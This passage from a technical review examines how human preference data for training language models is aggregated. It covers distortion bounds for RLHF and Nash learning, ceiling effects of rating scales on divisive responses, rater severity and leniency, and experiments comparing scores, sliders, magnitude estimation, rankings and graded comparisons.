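How often each unanimous verdict occurs therefore still reflects strength of preference. They also prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the language model directly and recovers the best policy must ignore disputed pairs.

This requires someone of every type to judge every pair, and enough noise that people with opposed tastes sometimes agree, so it does not justify ordinary data cleaning. For developers who can identify the types, Shirali and colleagues suggest the more practical method of training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

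Another way to recover how strongly people prefer one response to another is to ask them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that in pairwise comparisons, fixing a dangerous medical error and fixing a spelling mistake each count as one win, even when the same person judges both. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much labelers would pay to replace one response with another. They then divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so that nobody gained influence just by naming larger sums.

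### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large the loss can be, which an impossibility proof doesn't show. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

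In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a constant k. The higher k is, the more reliably people choose the response with higher utility. If people choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of cases, k is about 4.6.

When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

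(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

The bound is about 2.34 for k = 4.6, and adding more participants does not lower it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the bound rises with k because choices that follow utility perfectly no longer reveal how strong a preference is.

The proof uses a response that a minority loves. With k = 4.6, suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Each comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, because the minority chooses the special response nearly every time, while the majority favors the other response only slightly. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.19, against about 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many responses, a developer who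 sees only these votes can do no better than guess which one is special.

Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | about k/2 | about k/2 |
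| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | at least about k, at most of order k² | can grow exponentially with k |

The table applies to large values of k and unlimited data. For k = 4.6 and no limit on drift, the upper bound on RLHF's distortion is about 5.5. With a limit on drift, the distortion can be unbounded if the developer chooses the two responses in each pair in a correlated way.

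The exponential result isn't evidence that RLHF suppresses divisive responses, because in the example behind it the error favours a response that almost nobody wants. Nearly all comparisons in that example compare response A or B with C, which the starting model almost never writes. Most people like C best, get a little utility from A and get none from B, while a tiny minority values only B. A and B both usually lose to C, but the minority's votes give B a slightly better record. The limit on drift rules out C, which leaves A and B, and training favours B even though A has a much higher average utility.

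In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the starting model writes. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. When the two distributions match, its distortion is of order k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A mismatch multiplies that distortion by roughly the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, so only an extreme mismatch increases it greatly.

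Losses are smaller still in less hostile settings. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the results against ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning its own best fixed choice would have given it 28% more utility. A policy that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08.

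Two simulations with language models also suggest moderate errors. In *The Sign Estimator*, standard fitting disagreed with the average preference of a simulated population in 12% of cases. Shirali and colleagues simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium responses, and a standard reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. Both figures cover all pairs, so the error rate could be higher for strongly divisive responses.

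### Whether strong opinions should count for more

Average utility is the goal in all of these results, and Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where that seems right. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

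An average of unbounded utilities can give extreme opinions too much weight. Suppose 99% of people value a response at 1, and 1% value it at −100. Its average utility is −0.01, so the 1% have overruled everyone else. If utilities come from what people report, anyone can gain this power by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Raters can also gain by misreporting under the Borda count, but one rater can at most move a response from the bottom of their own ranking to the top.

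Ignoring the strength of preferences doesn't always protect people from responses they hate. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of people slightly prefer a response to the alternative and 30% strongly dislike it. Bradley-Terry fitting favours the response however intense the dislike is. The Borda count, known for finding compromises, can do so only if the pool contains them. With only two responses, it picks the one that more people prefer. A safety-minded developer might want to give strong objections more weight while still limiting the influence of strong enthusiasm. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that would allow this by estimating a range of utilities for each response.

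A few people can dominate if utility has no limit, but a developer can count strength of opinion within limits. Gölz and colleagues cap everyone's utility at 1, and a distortion of 2.34 is still unavoidable. In the example behind that figure, the 19% who love the special response outweigh the other 81% because the 81% care only a tenth as much. Whether the 19% should get their way depends on whether that difference is real, and a developer can't tell that from anonymous votes.

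## Studies of how raters use rating scales

The limits of a rating scale can make a good but divisive response rank below a worse one. How often this happens depends on how people use scales, which psychologists and survey researchers have measured in many settings, though seldom with chatbot responses.

### When averages get the order wrong

The best-known critique of averaging rating-scale scores is *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, by the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke. They surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert". Every article that analysed such ratings (68, according to the tutorial *Ordinal Models*) treated the scores as plain numbers, as one does when taking an average or running a t-test.

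Liddell and Kruschke show that this practice can produce false alarms, misses and reversals. The earlier ordered-probit example illustrates the first two. A mean opinion of 4.3 gives an average rating of 4.29 when the spread of opinions is 0.5 but only 3.85 when it is 2, so a large enough study would produce a false alarm, reporting a difference in quality that doesn't exist. Mean opinions of 4.56 and 4.0 gave the same average rating, so a comparison of averages would miss a real difference.

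The study uses star ratings of 36 films to show that averaging and an ordered-probit model can rank films in opposite orders. In one pair, the star averages clearly favour one film and the ordered-probit estimates clearly favour the other. The ordered-probit model also reproduces the number of ratings at each star level much better. The table shows two films on which the methods differ. Its last two rows come from an ordered-probit model that uses the same thresholds for all 36 films.

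| | *Miss Sloane* | *The Infiltrator* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 1,201 | 4,319 |
| 1 star | 15% | 4% |
| 2 stars | 5% | 5% |
| 3 stars | 4% | 12% |
| 4 stars | 10% | 31% |
| 5 stars | 66% | 48% |
| Average | 4.07 | 4.14 |
| Estimated mean opinion | about 6.5 | about 4.4 |
| Estimated spread | about 4.8 | about 1.7 |

*Miss Sloane* has the lower average, although the gap is small enough to be chance. Its estimated mean opinion is about two points higher.

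We should be careful with that 6.5, because nobody observed an opinion above 5. The bell curve has to be very wide to account for the 15% of viewers who gave one star, and because it is symmetric, it also implies that many viewers liked the film far more than five stars could express. That implication has no basis if the one-star ratings came from a separate group or from people who never watched the film.

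Some of the result holds without assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. If we pick one rating of each film at random, *Miss Sloane* has the higher rating 37% of the time and the lower one 27% of the time, and the two tie 36% of the time. The film data are therefore good evidence that an average describes a divisive item badly, but weaker evidence that *Miss Sloane*, the divisive film, is the better one.

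Liddell and Kruschke found that asking raters about several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and averaging the answers doesn't reduce the errors. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from question to question, but the top score cuts off high opinions on every question. If a divisive response loses 0.15 points on each of four qualities, it also loses 0.15 on their average. Liddell and Kruschke add that an analyst who treats the scores as plain numbers can't be sure of noticing the problem.

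### Ratings of machine-written text

Howcroft and Rieser extended this critique to generated text. They fitted ordered-probit models to six datasets of human ratings of summaries, chat replies, restaurant descriptions and other generated text. Each dataset held between 4,000 and 41,000 ratings, mostly on six-point scales.

Howcroft and Rieser then used the fitted thresholds and the variation between raters to simulate evaluations of two systems. Each simulated study had 3 or 10 raters per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance. They simulated each combination 100 times and counted how often a linear analysis and an ordinal analysis each found a significant difference.

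The ordinal analysis found the difference more often in every setting. Its advantage was largest when raters varied a lot and the difference was small, which is where the saving mentioned earlier comes from (ordinal analysis of 50 texts did about as well as linear analysis of 100). Differences are also usually small. In the real datasets, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were under three quarters of the distance between thresholds. With 100 texts and three ratings per text, the linear analysis would usually have less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

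This finding, though, concerns lost statistical power, not bias against divisive texts. In the simulations, the latent spread is the same for both systems, so the better system also has the higher expected average, and the linear analysis only needs more data to detect the difference. When one response is divisive and the other consensual, however, more data can make an analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

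Howcroft and Rieser included a dataset for which researchers had collected new ratings of the same restaurant descriptions, using more detailed instructions. The new raters agreed with each other more, so some of the original disagreement was about what the question meant. A developer could have removed that disagreement by clarifying the instructions, without changing anyone's tastes.

### Severe, lenient and extreme raters

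Educational testing companies need many people to grade essays consistently, so they have long studied individual scoring habits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) apply this work to AI in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. Severe raters give lower scores than other raters regardless of the response's quality, and lenient raters give higher ones. Some raters stay near the middle of the scale (centrality), while others mostly use its ends (extremity).

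The ordered-probit model represents each habit as a change in the thresholds. The next table applies the habits to the earlier pair of responses, a consensual one with a mean opinion of 4.0 and a divisive one with a mean of 4.3. Each row assumes that all raters share the habit.

| Habit | Consensual response | Divisive response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Lenient by one point | 4.84 | 4.36 |
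| Severe by one point | 3.00 | 3.21 |
| Never gives 1 or 5 | 3.84 | 3.47 |
| Gives 5 to anything above 3, otherwise 1 | 4.91 | 3.97 |
| Gives 5 to anything above 4.5, otherwise 1 | 1.63 | 2.84 |

Leniency roughly triples the divisive response's disadvantage because more opinions then exceed the top score. Severity removes the disadvantage. Lenient annotators are therefore a bigger concern here than harsh ones, so developers have reason to ask raters to use the top score sparingly.

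When raters avoid the ends of the scale, the gap can widen or narrow. Raters who never give a 5 in effect lower the ceiling to 4, which widens the gap. It can narrow if raters save the 5 for exceptional responses, because this leaves more room at the top. The earlier calculation with outer thresholds at 1 and 5 was a mild case of this, and the gap halved.

Raters who use only the ends of the scale are in effect voting for or against each response, so its average depends on the share who approve. A response that everyone finds decent easily beats a divisive one if raters give a 5 to anything decent, but loses badly if they reserve the 5 for excellent responses.

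While building a reward model for questions about research papers, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, had annotators score each question from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the scores were 1s or 5s, and the team switched to yes-or-no labels. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and whether a question refers to the paper's actual content is close to a yes-or-no matter, so I would expect ordinary annotators judging overall quality to use the ends of the scale less. The figure also pools many questions, so it doesn't mean that annotators disagreed. They may all have given 1s to the same questions and 5s to the same others.

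Statisticians can correct for some habits after the fact. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates raters' habits and the quality of responses together:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − that rater's threshold for k

A severe rater is less likely to give the higher of any two neighbouring scores. The separate thresholds capture whether a rater avoids or favours the ends of the scale. The model can distinguish a severe rater from a bad batch of responses only if raters' assignments overlap.

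Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this adjustment to 6,312 ratings that the AI company OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including several models and human writers, on four seven-point scales. Among the models, one called T5 had the highest raw average, and the best model trained with human feedback ranked third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries.

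This suggests that rater habits can change which system looks best. I wouldn't put much weight on the new ranking itself, because it depends on whether quality estimates from separate fits are comparable. The model had to be fitted separately for each source of summaries because a joint version could not be estimated.

More importantly here, the correction removes the effects of raters' harshness but does not show which responses are divisive. The formula gives each response a single quality and each rater a fixed way of using the scale. It has no term for a rater's taste for particular responses, so it treats real differences in taste as chance.

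### How often ratings reach the top

The limits matter most when many ratings sit at the top score, as they do in some datasets. Most of the 15 raters in the OpenAI data rarely used the lower scores and often gave a 7, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the upper scores apart. Either way, the scores give little information about which of two good summaries a rater liked more.

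Agreement between raters is also hard to interpret when ratings cluster at one score. If nearly everyone gives 7s, two raters will often match by chance. Pairs of raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

In other datasets, fewer ratings fall at the ends of the scale. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), people used seven-point scales to rate video captions that came from several sources and appeared with different delays. In every condition, less than 21% of the quality ratings were at the ends of the scale. Ratings of how well people understood the video were more concentrated, with up to 37% at the top.

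In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing a story with an AI about one's own life under a future policy changes one's views. To measure how much the scale's ceiling affected their results, they compared ordinary estimates with estimates from a Tobit model, which treats an answer at the top of the scale as "at least this much".

In the first experiment, people wrote about either science funding or an unrelated topic. In both groups, about 27% gave the highest answer to a question about whether science benefits people like them. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations with or without the correction. The clustering at the top of the scale did not visibly distort the estimate because it was equally common in both groups.

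The second experiment, on satellite cybersecurity, used sliders from 0 to 100, partly to avoid ceiling effects. Some people still chose the maximum, including a quarter of the treated group on one question. The treatment raised the share of maximum answers by 7 to 11 percentage points. The corrected effects were about 8% to 16% larger than the uncorrected ones. For example, the correction raised the estimate for personal importance from 0.62 to 0.72 standard deviations.

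So a ceiling can hide a modest part of a real difference even on a 101-point slider. We can't tell from these results how often a ceiling reverses a difference, because the Tobit model assumes that opinions are equally spread out in both groups. Under that assumption, which fails for divisive responses, the group with the higher mean opinion always has the higher expected average rating.

### Disagreement about particular texts

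A rater's habits affect every response they score. The scale can affect some responses more than others only if raters disagree more about those responses. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) looked for such differences by training models to predict, from a text alone, how much its ratings would vary.

The study used three datasets of people's judgements of offensive language, hate speech and toxic comments, averaging about 4, 11 and 5 ratings per text respectively. The best rank correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31. Some texts are therefore predictably more divisive than others, which random slips by raters could not explain. The correlations are moderate, but variance estimated from four or five ratings is noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1.

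A simpler model was trained to predict only what share of raters would score a text above the midpoint. It estimated how evenly raters would split nearly as well as the model that predicted the full set of scores, with correlations of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29.

Variance alone can't distinguish two opposed camps from a broad scatter of opinion. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an opposition index, calculated from the shares of low, middle and high ratings:

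opposition index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

The index is 1 when half the raters are at each end of the scale, and 0 when one end has none. Six people rated a joke about Donald Trump and fake news from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive). Three gave it a 0 and three gave it a 2, so its index is 1. If we count one and two stars as low and four and five as high, *Miss Sloane* has an index of about 0.38 and *The Infiltrator* about 0.16.

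The models' predictions were least accurate for texts with a high index, and they often underestimated how opposed the raters were. A developer who used such predictions to find divisive responses would probably miss some of the most divisive ones. Raters may disagree differently about offensiveness than about helpfulness, so the exact correlations may not hold for chatbot responses.

### The case for treating scores as plain numbers

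Many researchers average scores despite knowing all this. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from a leading human-computer interaction conference in 2024 and found no settled practice. The papers reported 71 analyses of variance, which treat scores as numbers, 126 uses of two common tests based only on ranks, and 10 uses of regression models designed for ordered scores.

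Defenders of averaging argue that standard methods are robust, and that a sum of answers to several related questions behaves much like a measurement. Likert himself recommended adding up the answers. But according to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that this defence doesn't apply to a single question. A 1-to-5 score for a response's quality comes from a single question, however many people answer it.

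There is practical evidence for averaging ratings. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* repeated its main analyses with ordinal models, and the effects of caption source, delay and their interaction all remained significant, even for the more compressed ratings of understanding.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers and calculated how unequal the steps between scores would have to be to reverse each one. Steps as unequal as people plausibly use could reverse about a quarter of the published well-being results, rising to about 60% if the steps can be any size. Of the estimates significant at the 0.1% level, roughly 95% stayed significant at the 5% level however the steps were spaced. Comparisons of the size of two effects were much less robust.

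Averaging is safest when one set of ratings stochastically dominates the other, which *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking first. One set dominates another if, for every score, it has at least as large a share of ratings above that score. Its average is then at least as high whatever values we assign to the scores, as long as higher scores get higher values. If neither set dominates the other, some assignment of values reverses the order of their averages.

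Their invented example compares how often 100 Marines and 100 college students feel sad, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 2.75 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 | 3.62 |

The students have the higher average, but more Marines are always sad and more Marines are never sad. Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that comparing these averages isn't meaningful. The same goes for *Miss Sloane*, which has larger shares of both one-star and five-star ratings than *The Infiltrator*. It will usually also go for a divisive response compared with one that raters agree on, because the divisive response has a larger share of its ratings at each end of the scale.

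That conclusion seems too strict to me, because some reversals need much stranger values than others. Kaiser and Lepinteur's scale measures this strangeness from 0 (equal steps) to 1. They placed people's actual use of rating scales at 0.105 to 0.151.

| Comparison | Inequality of steps needed to reverse the order |
|---|---|
| *Miss Sloane* and *The Infiltrator* | 0.08 |
| The divisive and consensual responses in the worked example | 0.11 |
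| Marines and students | 0.66 |

If only the top value changed, "always" would have to count as more than 13.7 instead of 5 for the Marines to have the higher average. Hardly anyone uses a scale like that, so in practice the students' average stays higher. *Miss Sloane* would move ahead if five stars counted as only about 5.4.

The figures for the film pair and the worked example are within or below the range that Kaiser and Lepinteur found. However, the steps would also have to be larger at the top of the scale, and their methods gave conflicting results on whether they are. The calculation also favors averages in one way, because it gives every 5 the same value, while the 5s for a divisive response may reflect stronger opinions than the 5s for one that raters agree on.

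Treating scores as plain numbers is therefore reasonable when a developer wants to separate good responses from bad ones, or when raters disagree about equally over all the responses being compared. It is least reliable for choosing between a response that divides raters and one they agree on when the two have nearly the same average score.

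## Experiments that change the rating format

A developer who worries about averaging scores can change the rating format. Researchers have compared many formats on product reviews, summaries, translations and chatbot responses, mostly by measuring how well raters agreed and how long rating took. They did not report in any of these experiments whether divisive responses did better in one format than in another.

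Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for that missing result. If half the raters love a response and half dislike it, they will agree less in a format that records both opinions at full strength than in one that pulls both toward the middle of the scale. A format can therefore look more reliable because it hides real disagreement. Agreement figures are still useful for spotting formats that produce mostly noise.

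### Scoring and comparing the same responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) comes closest to a direct test on chatbot responses. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. One group of 13 annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scored response in each pair as the preferred one.

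| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different verdicts on about 59% of pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, but on 14.2% of all pairs the formats favored opposite responses. They agreed on about 41% of pairs, which is weak agreement because two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would agree on about 33% by chance.

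The scale itself may have caused little of this disagreement. Different people did the two tasks, and people also disagree within one format. When Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, the two matched only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. For a third set of judgements, annotators saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. Those scores implied a different verdict from the separately collected scores in 58% of pairs. Both sets of scores used the same scale, so its limits can't explain the difference.

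It is also unclear what each format favours. According to the paper's summary, people gave denser responses higher scores but put more weight on accuracy when comparing responses. One of its detailed examples shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", and neither response managed it. In a direct comparison, two of three annotators preferred the denser response, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle while the other response was "kind of boring". Annotators who scored the responses separately gave the riddle 2, 1 and 2 for breaking the rules, and the duller response 4, 4 and 5. Comparison helped the livelier response here, but a single example is weak evidence.

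Bansal and colleagues came closest to measuring divisiveness when they looked at how evenly the votes split. For each pair, they counted a vote for one response as +1, a vote for the other as −1 and a tie as 0, then added up four annotators' votes. The score averaged 0.50 where the two formats agreed and 0.36 where they disagreed, so votes were more balanced where the formats disagreed. But four ties and a two-against-two split both add up to 0, so the score doesn't distinguish pairs the annotators rated as ties from pairs that divided them.

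### The format used for evaluation can change the winner

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels because the human dataset was too small. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses, and the researchers kept the one that each reward model scored highest. People compared these responses with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

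When people compared responses directly, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time. Selecting responses with the score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selecting them with the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people gave scores instead, the score-trained model produced the larger gain, 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

That second difference is too small to mean much alone. The reversal was clearer in a repeat with a different kind of reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The score-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge scored responses, and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. The reversal persisted when the researchers converted the scores into wins and losses before training, so the different loss functions didn't cause it. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore overestimate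 the improvement.

Ratings and pairwise preferences agree much better when the same annotators give both in one sitting, as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference. When those annotators strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness score was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases.

Wang and colleagues found little difference between their best reward model trained on scores and their best one trained on comparisons. Training one model first on scores and then on comparisons raised the best RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7, which suggests that each format provided information the other lacked. These results can't show how either format treats divisive responses, because the team removed the most disputed pairs before training on comparisons.

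### Longer scales

A longer scale can have finer steps, more room at the top, or neither. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to grade 150 items, including chatbot responses, summaries and possibly toxic sentences, on three scales. The table gives intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when graders give identical scores. The first column shows the reliability of the students' average score, and the second compares that average with the six models' average.

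| Scale | Students' average | Students and models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

People and models agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale. The longest scale came a close second, so the result isn't evidence that shorter scales are better. Graders could also use fractions, so 3.7 out of 5 expressed the same judgement as 74 out of 100. The experiment mainly shows that the way people and models use numbers depends on the range they are given.

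The best scale also depended on the task. On 25 items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the 0-to-10 scale had the highest correlation at 0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0 to 5 and 0.470 for 0 to 100. Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores before comparing them with the models' scores, and they give no separate results for items on which the students disagreed.

None of these experiments tested the change that restored the right order in the worked example with one divisive and one consensual response. That change kept the five existing scores and added a 6 and a 7 above them.

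### Sliders

With a slider, the rater moves a marker to any point between two labelled ends, and the software usually stores the position as a number from 0 to 100. The marker's starting position can influence the answer. A visual analogue scale avoids this by showing an empty line for the rater to click on.

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared a slider and an empty line with a seven-point scale. Ten annotators per format judged how positive or negative each of 100 Amazon reviews was. The reliability of a single rating was 0.74 for the seven-point scale, 0.74 for the slider and 0.64 for the empty line. The average ratings tracked the reviewers' own star ratings about equally well in all three formats, with correlations of 0.88. Annotators were fastest with the slider.

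*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Belz and Kow likewise found that continuous and discrete scales gave similar results, although raters preferred the continuous ones. Sliders therefore seem to be no slower or less reliable than discrete scales, but they only add finer steps and leave the upper limit in place.

The material people rate can matter more than the rating format. When Han and colleagues used the same slider for replies in a conversation, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3. The quality of a reply is more a matter of taste than the sentiment of a review, which is largely a fact about the text, so I would not assume that reliability figures from reviews apply to chatbot training.

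### Open-ended numbers

Magnitude estimation has no top score, so a rater can always give a higher number to a response that seems far better than any before it. The rater gives the first response any positive number and then scores later ones in proportion, so a response that seems twice as good gets twice the number. In a common variant, raters score every response against a reference with a set value.

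*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four rating formats on replies to 50 Reddit conversations. In two of them, raters gave each reply a number from 0 to 999 relative to a human-written reply, which was worth 100 in one version and a value calculated by software in the other. In the other two formats, raters used a six-point scale or ranked the replies from best to worst. A separate group of 40 raters used each format.

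| Format | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 | 33 minutes |
| Numbers relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 minutes |
| Numbers relative to a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 minutes |
| Best-to-worst order | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 minutes |

Rating with open-ended numbers took about 30% longer than using the six-point scale and produced more agreement, though the agreement score of 0.95 was not statistically significant. Some of that agreement may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Ratings of readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79 when the reference was worth 100, but only 0.1 on the six-point scale, and Santhanam and Shaikh suggest anchoring as one likely reason. If they are right, the reference increases agreement partly by discouraging the extreme numbers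 that the format is supposed to allow.

The choice of average can also hide disagreement again. Open-ended ratings vary so widely that researchers often take logarithms first, as Santhanam and Shaikh did before measuring agreement. Suppose one rater gives a response 400 and another gives it 25. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100, the same as for a response that both raters scored 100. The ordinary average is 212.5, which gives more weight to the first rater's high score but also lets any rater dominate the result by entering an enormous number.

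*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a large competition for systems that turn data into text. Raters judged five outputs at a time on a continuous scale without given end points, a method that had made ratings more consistent in earlier work. The organizers then calculated the final results with TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rank game players by who beat whom. TrueSkill uses only the order of the outputs, so the final results did not take into account how far apart raters had scored them.

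*Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) describes an experiment in which people used magnitude estimation to judge the relevance of 4,269 documents to search topics. Their combined judgements closely followed those made on a coarse scale. This supports the method's accuracy, but agreement across thousands of documents could easily hide large changes in the scores of the few that divided people.

### Best-worst choices and rankings

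In best-worst scaling, the rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons. A simple score for an item is the share of times raters picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

That score handles divisive responses badly, because a response that half the raters call the best and half call the worst gets 0, the same as a bland response that nobody picks as either. The format also has the same ceiling as pairwise comparisons, because a response can't do better than being picked as best every time.

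The work involved in ranking depends on how many items must be ranked together. Ranking was the quickest format in Santhanam and Shaikh's experiment, where each conversation had only a few replies. Large collections are harder to rank. Han and colleagues sorted thousands of reviews by repeatedly showing annotators the current best and worst items alongside two new ones, which divided the collection into three groups. They then repeated this within each group, producing 27 ordered groups after three rounds. Each round covers the whole collection again, so three rounds take three times as much work as one. Han and colleagues concluded that a slider gives similar results for much less work.

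Rankings can be more reliable than scores when the items really differ. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 annotators per task judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles, either by ranking them or by scoring them on a seven-point scale. For coherence, chance-corrected agreement was 0.43 with rankings and 0.22 with scores, and rankings took less annotator time to give a dependable result. For repetition, agreement was higher with scores (0.27) than with rankings (0.18).

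Most of the repetition scores were 7s, and a 7 meant that the summary didn't repeat itself at all. The ranking format didn't allow ties, so annotators had to invent an order for summaries that were equally free of repetition, and some complained. A high share of top scores therefore doesn't always indicate a ceiling effect, where the scale fails to record some of the annotators' opinions. That is more likely when the question is about overall quality, which has no natural maximum.

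Other comparisons of scores with relative judgements mostly favour relative judgements. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2007 study of machine translation in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they gave scores than when they ranked outputs. According to the *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), Belz and Kow found that preference judgements were better at detecting differences between systems and less affected by differences between raters. Being less affected by differences between raters may not be an advantage for divisive responses, because a developer would need to see those differences.

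### Comparisons with strength of preference

For its graded comparisons, HelpSteer2-Preference offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for each side, with no tie, plus an option for rejecting both responses. Wang and colleagues got the best results from Bradley-Terry training when they multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, m, from 1 to 3:

loss = −m × log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

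If a developer applied this formula to each annotator's judgement separately, the best-fitting gap between A and B would be

s(A) − s(B) = log(total strength of preferences for A / total strength of preferences for B)

Suppose three of ten annotators find A much better and seven find B slightly better. Counting votes puts B ahead by log(7/3), or about 0.85. If "much better" counts as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, A totals 9 and B totals 7, so the minority's stronger preference puts A ahead by log(9/7), or about 0.25.

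This works only up to the top grade, so it makes no difference whether someone finds A three times better or a hundred times better. If everyone else slightly prefers B, the people who find A much better must make up more than a quarter of the annotators for A to win. Wang and colleagues also merged the judgements for each pair into one overall strength before training, so their reward model's training data did not show the opposing votes separately.

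Raters agree only moderately on these grades. Before the data were cleaned, agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 on a measure that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. Developers don't always use the grades they collect. Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, then merged the top two and threw away the comparisons with weaker preferences, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

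Liu and colleagues trained reward models on labels with two, three or five levels to test whether finer grades improve accuracy. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with three levels and did not improve further with five. However, a strong existing reward model generated all the labels, so the results don't reflect the inconsistency of human raters.

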